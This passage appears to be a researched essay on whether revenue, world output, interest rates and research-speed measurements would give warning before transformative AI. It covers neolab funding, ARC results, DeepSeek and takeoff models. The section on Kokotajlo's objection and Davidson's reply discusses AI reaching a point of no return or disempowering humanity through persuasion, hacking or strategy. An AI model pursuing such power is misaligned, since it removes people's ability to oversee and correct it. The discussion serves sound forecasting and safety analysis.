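David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, objects to relying on human text to train AI. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel, a wonderful shortcut that runs out. His agents would learn in simulated worlds by trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with a former student. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning,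 and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He wants agents that never stop learning, whereas today's models stop when their training ends. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company to work on the same problem.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees with LeCun that today's systems are not enough, but unlike LeCun, he didn't call for a completely different approach. He said that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI. He told the Davos audience that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and estimated that it was five to ten years away. The gaps he listed included continuous learning, long-term memory, better planning, and learning from a few examples.

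It may also be hard to say afterwards whether LeCun or his opponents were right. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates "evolutions" of the current approach, which large research communities are already pursuing on the biggest models, from true paradigm shifts. It names explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift, but also describes robust internal world models as a key direction for agents built with the current approach. If Google added a world model to Gemini and the result was transformative, both sides could claim to have been right.

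### What researchers were asked

People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, as proof that the field agrees with LeCun. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

The question covered all current approaches, not only language models, and specified no date for AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 after one modest new idea would have given the same answer as someone who expects it in 2100. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 percent took the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent took those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share who took the AGI questions was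 between those two, the 76 percent comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to reply.

Many of these people seem to have favored older methods. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The survey is decent evidence that doubts about scaling were common among academics in early 2025, but weak evidence about what the people training the largest models thought. It also predates everything those models did in 2026.

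### The case for carrying on

Supporters of the present approach point to its record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its computing power and data, remarkably consistent. Dario Amodei said at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. The first deadline falls in January 2027.

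Results from 2026 on the ARC-AGI-3 test bear directly on what the critics say is missing. The test is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard test software. The model scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing its context, the information available to it as it works.

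That is very fast progress on learning something new, which Byrnes, Sutton and Hassabis all consider a weakness of today's leading approach. The difference between the two September scores suggests that engineers can partly make up for this weakness from outside the model, by helping it keep track of what it has found out. But success at simple games doesn't show that a model can handle the physical world, so this progress need not change LeCun's view. ARC Prize did not claim that the model was AGI.

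Developers of the leading approach have also adopted some of its critics' ideas. They now train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, so the approach Silver is trying to replace already uses his method. He is betting that reinforcement learning works better as the main form of training.

### How long would a new approach take?

If the critics are right, the delay could still be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that if *a* years have passed since the last event of some kind, the wait for the next one will probably be about *a* more. In the version that fits the essay's numbers, the chance of still waiting after another *t* years is

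*a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, there is a 25 percent chance within about five years and a 50 percent chance within about sixteen. So someone who thinks language models are a dead end can still believe there is a substantial chance of a replacement before 2032.

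The rule is crude, and it also gives a 25 percent chance that the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer will take more than 27 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a more pessimistic view that fits such a long wait, in which current systems can't reach AGI or invent the design that would. But the number of AI researchers has grown enormously, which should shorten the wait.

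The essay's most important point for anyone watching investment is that a better method could now be scaled up soon after its discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, and they have now done that. A laboratory that found something better in 2030 could try it in an existing data centre the same month. In the past, years of conspicuous spending usually came between a cheap first version and its large effect. The spending on language models may already have built what their replacement would need, in which case there would be no new surge of investment to serve as a warning. This depends on the new method running well on existing chips. *From AGI to ASI* mentions brain-like and analogue hardware among the possible shifts, and a method that needed those would require new factories, which everyone would notice.

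### Laboratories with money and no product

Journalists call the new companies "neolabs". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Less than 35 percent (at most about ten) had anything for sale, and slightly more than half had published code.

Some neolabs still work with language models. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and sells a service for customising them. The laboratories below have moved further from today's leading approach, or appear to have.

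| Laboratory | Approach | Money raised | Date | Revenue | Published work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Mostly secret; draws on neglected features of the brain | $1 billion, $2 billion, then about $5 billion | September 2024, April 2025, July 2026 | None | None |
| AMI Labs | World models that predict abstract descriptions | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | None expected soon | JEPA research by LeCun and colleagues; plans to release code |
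| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning in simulated worlds | $1.1 billion | 2026 | None reported | Silver and Sutton's essay of 2025, which predates the company |
| World Labs | World models of three-dimensional scenes | $1 billion | February 2026 | Sells a scene-building tool; amount undisclosed | The tool itself |

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in 2024 and plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. Money.it's *La startup da 50 dipendenti e nessun prodotto* notes that SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in seven months, while it had no product, demonstration or published study. Outsiders don't know exactly how much money it has. *The Economist* puts the total at $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. Nvidia and SSI didn't disclose the size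 of Nvidia's stake, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

AMI Labs has been far more open. It started with about a dozen employees, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said publicly that it was not the usual start-up that has revenue in six months. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, he explains that the company begins with fundamental research. Its first partner and earliest user is Nabla, a medical software company that LeBrun co-founded. LeCun's circle released new papers on JEPA in late May. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), they supported the theory behind the method but showed that current models built on it are still brittle.

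Christiano said in 2021 that people would invest in AI largely on hope, and these laboratories are a clear example, since their investors can't have been extrapolating from sales. Investment is therefore a better warning sign than revenue in these cases. Anyone who read the business pages would know that all four companies exist, but the first three wouldn't show up in a total of AI revenue.

Yudkowsky could also cite the neolabs, because AMI Labs and Ineffable have each raised almost exactly the $1 billion he imagined going into the decisive idea. Everybody can see these labs, but 29 well-funded neolabs are pursuing different theories, so an investor who hears that one has raised another billion dollars learns very little about whether its theory is true.

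These founders also behave as if they need more than a handful of chips. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI plans to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months of Nvidia's investment. Ineffable is renting Nvidia's latest chips from Google, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investigators who track chips should therefore be able to see these projects grow, even if they learn nothing about the results. Their demand for chips counts somewhat against Byrnes's picture of a breakthrough on ten chips, though people who can raise a billion dollars will naturally choose research that uses the money.

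### Who gets funded?

All these founders were famous before they asked for money. A partner at Sequoia, which co-led Ineffable's round, said that "less than a handful of people" had done truly foundational work and that Silver was one of them. Two Sequoia partners flew to London to see him, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he saw SSI's research before investing, but everyone else has to rely on his word and Sutskever's.

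Less famous people have similar doubts. The Associated Press's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he had hit a dead end. SpAItial, another European world-model company, raised $13 million in its first round, about an eightieth of what AMI Labs raised. Fame probably explains much of that gap, though the companies' different plans may explain some of it.

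A survey of funded laboratories can't measure how many good ideas went unfunded. Investors will evidently fund unproven approaches when a famous researcher proposes them, so LeCun's or Silver's idea is less likely to take everybody by surprise. But this is almost no evidence about whether people would notice an unknown neuroscientist with the right theory of the cortex.

The large companies might not look for such people either. LeCun complains that everyone in Silicon Valley is pursuing the same approach, and Tworek said that his kind of fundamental research was no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* also argues that the leading companies won't risk new methods while scaling still works. It expects them to turn within months to the ideas they already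 have if scaling stops working.

### Two very small models

Small groups with unusual designs have already surprised the field, at least on puzzles. Each task in ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of the games described above, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. It beat several language models thousands of times its size on these tasks. In October Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, did better with her Tiny Recursive Model, which had 7 million parameters and took a few days to train on four H100 chips.

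The scores below come from ARC Prize's own tests on puzzles that it doesn't publish.

| System | Released | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 15.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | June 2025 | 27 million | 32% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | October 2025 | 7 million | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Undisclosed | 98% |

ARC Prize then tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model to find out why it worked. The model has two linked modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, which its inventors compared to the brain. When the testers swapped in an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score changed by only about five percentage points. A loop in which the model tries to improve its own answer mattered much more. The first round of improvement added 13 points.

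They also found that most of the model's performance came from training on the example grids of the test puzzles. When they trained it on nothing else, it solved 31 percent of the public puzzles, compared with 41 percent after the full training. A language model gets no such training on the test puzzles, so the table makes the small models look better by comparison than they are. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the small models scored only 2 and 6.2 percent.

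These models are therefore poor evidence that somebody has a cheap route to general intelligence. They do show that a single researcher can find a method that beats far larger systems on a closely watched test, without first earning any revenue. But within five months of the Tiny Recursive Model's release, Gemini scored more than twice as high, at 52 cents per puzzle compared with the smaller model's $1.76. Both inventors published their methods and code immediately, so any specialist could study them, though an investor who followed funding would have had no reason to.

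### DeepSeek

Investors can be surprised even by a company that uses the same approach as its competitors. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

DeepSeek's R1 was a large transformer trained on text and then by reinforcement learning, so it belongs to the funded class on any reasonable definition. Investors had missed who could build such a model and how cheaply. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek belonged to a Chinese hedge fund and had no outside investors, so it had no funding rounds to report. It trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would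 draw about 2 megawatts, well below the size at which researchers have reliably spotted data centres in satellite images.

Specialists had plenty of notice, however. DeepSeek's previous model had set off a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024. DeepSeek previewed R1 in November and published V3 and its costs in December, a month before the crash. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 four months before R1.

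DeepSeek caught up with the leaders but did not overtake them, as Christiano expects in a crowded field. The market's reaction fits his view less well. Investors were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on this class of technology and the relevant papers were free, yet they took a month to react and then reacted all at once. Yudkowsky had complained about a similar market reaction to Evergrande.

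### How much of the money goes elsewhere?

There is no reliable estimate of the share of AI funding that goes to other approaches, but a rough one can be made. Private AI investment worldwide reached $344.7 billion in 2025, up 127.5 percent, according to Stanford University's AI Index as cited by Money.it. That implies about $152 billion in 2024 and $496 billion over the two years. The neolabs' $23 billion is 4.6 percent of the two-year total, but it includes money for companies that work on language models, such as Thinking Machines. SSI, AMI Labs, Ineffable, World Labs and General Intuition (another world-model company, which raised $134 million) together account for about $11.3 billion, or 2.3 percent.

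Even that share is probably too high, because much of the money arrived in 2026, when OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in one round. But it leaves out universities and whatever Google DeepMind and its rivals spend internally on new methods, which could easily be more than all the neolabs have. Labels are also unreliable. LeBrun himself predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds.

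The answer depends mostly on SSI, which accounts for about 70 percent of the $11.3 billion. Globes reported in an August headline that SSI was preparing a language model. If so, the alternatives' share falls to about 0.7 percent. World models would then have about 0.4 percent and Silver's approach 0.2 percent, both below the 1 percent at which a forecaster might list a line of research as funded. SSI's 1.6 percent is well above that threshold, but the forecaster wouldn't know which approach to list it under.

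## How much warning time would revenue, growth and markets give?

If the decisive system comes from a kind of AI that investors already fund, someone's financial figures should show signs that it is coming. How much warning those figures give depends on how fast they are growing and how large they will be when the system arrives.

If the developers that don't report their AI revenue add a quarter to OpenAI and Anthropic's $108 billion a year, which is a guess, the total is $135 billion. If revenue multiplies by *m* every year, the time it needs to reach a target is

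years = log(target / current revenue) / log(*m*)

| Growth per year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Threefold | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 4.6-fold | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The third row assumes that Anthropic's growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 continues for a year and applies to the whole industry. Ten trillion dollars is about a twelfth of world output, and is roughly where the slow-takeoff predictions for AI revenue begin.

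Errors in the estimate of today's revenue hardly affect when revenue would reach $10 trillion. If the true figure is twice as high, that date comes about eight months sooner at threefold annual growth and less than four months sooner at tenfold. The growth rate matters much more, and it has changed a lot from one quarter to the next.

Faster growth also shortens the warning that a fixed revenue threshold gives. A government that waits for AI revenue to pass $1 trillion would have 2.1 years before it reaches $10 trillion if revenue triples each year, and one year if it grows tenfold each year. If transformative AI arrives when revenue is $500 billion, the threshold gives no warning. To turn the table into warning times, a forecaster has to know how high AI revenue will be when AI becomes transformative.

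### Turning revenue into a date

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, tried to estimate a number of this kind. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) aimed to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. An Automated Coder is a milestone on the way to transformative AI, and might come well before it.

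They start from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. So far, the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so they assume

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

They then guess the leading developer's revenue when it has an Automated Coder, and work out when the index will be high enough to produce that revenue. Because the formula depends on the index rather than the date, it can allow for slower data centre construction or for AI that speeds up AI research.

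The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual growth in revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about that fast for several years. The forecasters thought growth would soon slow, so they assumed it would be five- to sevenfold a year. The revenue at which the Automated Coder arrives is also a guess, but the faster revenue grows, the less an error in that guess changes the predicted date. At sixfold growth, a guess ten times too high makes the predicted date about 15 months late.

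A bigger problem is that revenue can change even if the models don't. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and its profit margin on serving them. A company whose AI has become good at research might move chips from serving customers to doing research. Its revenue growth would then slow while its research sped up.

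The three forecasters put more weight on a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would need about 20. He assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The forecasters found it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what it would earn. However, companies publish their revenue, while outsiders have to estimate uplift, mostly from staff surveys and small experiments.

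Kokotajlo got similar dates from revenue, uplift and METR's time horizons, and took the agreement as some reason for confidence. The forecasters admit they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post raised familiar doubts about revenue, citing problems such as supplier-financed deals and price competition. One added that many businesses were only trying AI out.

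In an early check of the AI 2027 scenario against events, the forecasters found revenue at 80 percent of its predicted level but research uplift at only 17 percent, according to a discussion at Second Thoughts. An observer who used revenue to estimate how much AI was helping with research would have badly overestimated it at that point. Revenue later overtook the prediction.

### When would world output move?

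AI revenue has to become very large before it is visible in world output. The table below starts from AI revenue of $135 billion and world output of $120 trillion, and counts every new dollar of AI revenue as a dollar of extra output. This probably overstates the effect at first, because some of the revenue replaces other spending.

| Year | Revenue at threefold growth | Added to world growth | Revenue at tenfold growth | Added to world growth |
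| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.4 trillion | 0.2 points | $1.4 trillion | 1 point |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | 0.7 points | $13.5 trillion | 10 points |
| 3 | $3.6 trillion | 2 points | | |
| 4 | $10.9 trillion | 6 points | | |

World growth often varies by half a point or more from year to year, so if revenue triples each year, an economist probably wouldn't notice anything until the third year, about a year before revenue reaches $10 trillion. If revenue grows tenfold each year, the unmistakable jump in world growth comes in the same year that revenue passes $10 trillion, so output gives almost no extra warning. Growth can also jump for other reasons, as in 2021, when world output grew by about 6 percent because it was recovering from the pandemic.

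Christiano's test asks whether output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is an even later sign, because nobody can confirm the four-year doubling until the fourth year's figures come out. The test works better for classifying a takeoff afterwards.

AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's later scenario, shows how output could give a long warning. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and real output grows by 50 percent in 2032, then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *FP! Week In Review #41*, considers these economics absurd. If such growth is possible, the surge in output comes eight years before superintelligence because governments hold back the most powerful systems. If output first doubled within a year in 2033, Christiano would call the takeoff slow only if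 growth had averaged about 10 percent a year from 2029 to 2031.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to affect how things turn out, and that world output might not change much before then. An AI could bring about that point by being very good at persuasion, hacking, military strategy or AI research, without first adding much to world output. Similarly, no boom in world output warned the Aztecs before Hernán Cortés took over their empire.

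He also argued that people use slow growth in output as a proxy for several things that may not accompany it, such as early accidents that alert everyone, many competing projects, and general awareness of the danger. For example, output could double in four years while one company stayed far ahead of the rest.

One reply is Christiano's premise that a slightly worse system would be nearly as valuable. In 2023, Davidson considered Kokotajlo's scenario and gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to output when it first became able to disempower humanity. He reasoned that $3 trillion corresponded to only about 6 percent of cognitive work, while an AI able to take over could probably do more than 85 percent. He also expected people to be trying hard to make money from AI and to prevent it from becoming able to take over.

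But Davidson's estimate also assumed that powerful AI would be hard to build. He thought AGI was unlikely by 2030, which left plenty of time for the economy to use weaker systems. Revenue of $135 billion is less than a twentieth of his $3 trillion, and would take 2.8 years to reach that level even if it tripled every year. If an AI able to take over is possible in 2027 or 2028, Kokotajlo's objection is much stronger than Davidson's 15 percent suggests.

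### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. AI could "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from using it for that task and could reorganise to do so within a year.

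World output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labour, so automating 20 percent of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson's starting point is about the same size as the larger target in the revenue table. But AI could be able to do that much work years before customers were paying for it.

He measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that use it:

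effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that training AI to do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20 percent of them, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. A factor of 10,000 is four tenfold steps. In a simple version with no help from AI, developers cover about half a step a year, so takeoff lasts eight years.

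| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| Simple version, with human research and investment only | 8 years |
| More realistic limits on human research and investment | 12 years |
| The same, with AI automating research | 5 years |
| Median when the uncertain inputs vary | 3 years |

Investment shortens takeoff because developers can buy more chips and use a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. In the simple version, they cover about 0.7 steps a year while that share is rising and 0.4 afterwards. The whole distance takes under six years at the faster rate and ten at the slower one. So if investors spend heavily before AI can do 20 percent of the work, their spending gives some warning and leaves less room for further investment to speed up takeoff.

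Davidson expected a "wakeup", when everyone would realise that AI was a big deal and spending on it would rise as munitions spending does in wartime. He placed it around 2034, but in 2023 Astral Codex Ten already called that far too late. Spending rose much earlier than he had guessed, and over several years rather than after one wakeup.

Automation has a larger effect. As AI takes over more research, software and hardware improve faster, so the next system arrives sooner and takes over still more. Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8. He also included growth in the number of human researchers, but found that each additional one helps less, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work.

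In 2023 he gave about a 10 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three months, 25 percent that it would last less than a year, 50 percent less than three years, and 80 percent less than ten. He said these numbers were still changing a lot. His median rises from three years to five if takeoff is measured from when AI can do 20 percent of AI research tasks to when it can do all of them. People who can see inside the laboratories might therefore get about two years more notice than people watching the wider economy.

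The calculation assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up the current kind of AI, so it cannot estimate the warning time for Byrnes's brain-like AI. It also leaves out deployment delays. Davidson guessed that even if people kept AI under control, they would need about ten years to deploy it across most of the economy, so revenue could trail far behind AI's capabilities.

### How the estimates have moved

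In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast AI would progress once it had fully automated the work of improving AI software. They gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time.

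The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model forecast the Automated Coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034 (一色, 2026, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). The gap of just over three years is close to Davidson's median, but the two estimates start and end at different points.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts were earlier, and they moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it had moved to November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030 and Halstead's was January 2029. Someone relying on Kokotajlo's forecast would have thought in January that nearly four years were left, and in August that 15 months were.

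METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the evidence is consistent with anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

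Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. If nobody deliberately slows down, they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that 2027 is possible but puts the probability somewhat below 50 percent.

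Davidson had associated a speed-up of 1.7 with AI able to do about a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, worth some $10 trillion a year. Actual AI revenue is a little over 1 percent of that. Either research at an AI company is much easier to automate than other work, or today's AI could already do far more than anyone is paying for. Both are probably true to some extent, and in either case revenue has been a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research.

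Anthropic's revenue may have given a weak signal. Its growth rate rose sharply in early 2026, a few months after METR thinks the acceleration began. But growth fell back in the third quarter, though there was no sign that research had slowed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this puzzle with Christiano in November.

In the same interview, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Even if AI revenue grew tenfold in that year, it would reach only about $1.4 trillion. So Christiano now takes seriously a future in which superintelligence arrives while AI revenue is around 1 percent of world output, far less than he once expected. He said the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting much slower AI progress.

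### Why interest rates should rise

Bond yields depend on what investors expect, so in principle they could move years before output does. The relevant measure is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation.

Suppose somebody is deciding whether to save another dollar for a year. She expects her spending to grow at a rate *g*, and an extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer. In the standard model its value is 1/*c*^γ, where *c* is her spending and γ, called risk aversion, sets how quickly extra money loses its value. She also discounts next year by a rate of time preference, ρ. Saving is just worthwhile when the dollar she gives up today is worth as much to her as the 1 + *r* dollars she gets back:

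1/*c*^γ = (1 + *r*) / [(1 + ρ) × *c*^γ × (1 + *g*)^γ]

Rearranging gives 1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^γ, which for small rates is approximately

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

With time preference of 1 percent, risk aversion of 1 and expected growth of 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone came to expect growth of 20 percent, the rate would be about 21 percent. When people expect to be rich soon, they want to borrow and spend now, so lenders can charge them more interest.

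Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that everybody dies, money saved for next year is worth about 10 percent less, which adds roughly 10 points to the interest rate. This makes interest rates easier to interpret than share prices, which might rise if investors expect AI to make companies rich and fall if they expect it to kill everybody.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what is known. They compared countries and found that higher expected growth tends to go with higher long-term real rates. At the time, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid only about 1.5 percent above inflation. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably not close or long-term bonds were badly mispriced.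 Anyone who believed the bonds were mispriced could bet on rates rising, or borrow at the low rates and spend the money.

### What a low rate rules out

A low rate on a long bond is weaker evidence than the 21 percent example suggests, because investors can be uncertain. Let *p* be the probability that, before a bond matures, AI either kills everyone or makes them so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them. At worst, the bond loses a fraction *p* of its value today. For a bond that makes one payment after *T* years, the largest possible increase in its annual yield is

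−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

| Probability before the bond matures | 5-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 33% | 8.1 points | 4.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 13.9 points | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance within 30 years, the 30-year yield would rise by at most 0.4 percentage points, and nobody could distinguish that from a rise caused by worries about government debt. But if they gave it a one-in-three chance within five years, five-year yields could rise by as much as eight points, which would be obvious. Rates can therefore show that most investors are convinced, but not that a few are starting to worry.

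*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors either lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely.

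Prices react only to surprises, so yields could fall after the release of a very capable model if investors had expected a better one. A fall in yields therefore doesn't show that investors were unimpressed by AI in general. The study also covers only a few releases, all of them before the acceleration that METR found.

Interest rates can also mislead for other reasons. Uncertainty makes people save more, which pushes rates down. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs might buy bonds for safety even if they expect the economy as a whole to boom. Andrews and Farboodi did not think changes in uncertainty explained their results, but uncertainty could matter more in a much larger shock. Rates also depend on inflation, government deficits and central banks. Technology companies can push rates up by borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, even if the data centres turn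 out to be a waste of money.

The people with the best information may not have enough money to move prices. The public holds roughly $30 trillion of US government debt, and an AI researcher who is certain that interest rates are too low can bet only a tiny fraction of that. Someone who expects a catastrophe would also benefit from the bet only if other investors changed their minds early enough for the winnings to be spent.

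The economist Tyler Cowen asks people who expect disaster why they don't bet against the stock market. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who does expect disaster, discussed the question in October 2026 in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, where the part on interest rates has the heading "Where Cowen Has Me". Low interest rates seem to be good evidence that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But they are much weaker evidence that it isn't coming, especially since investors took a month to react to DeepSeek's published costs.

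The table compares these signs, along with direct measurement of research speed of the kind METR attempted at Anthropic.

| Sign | Likely lead | False alarms | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI revenue | Already visible, but perhaps only one to four more years | A profitable technology that levels off | Niche approaches, and research that speeds up while sales slow |
| World output | About a year before AI revenue reaches $10 trillion if revenue triples annually, and almost none if it grows tenfold | Recovery from a recession or pandemic | A point of no return that comes before wide use |
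| Real interest rates | Years if investors foresee it, and none if they don't | Deficits, central-bank policy, borrowing for data centres | Small probabilities, and dangers that few investors believe in |
| Speed of research inside developers | Perhaps months to a few years | A temporary spurt, or staff who overestimate how much AI helps them | Developers that refuse access, and small unknown projects |
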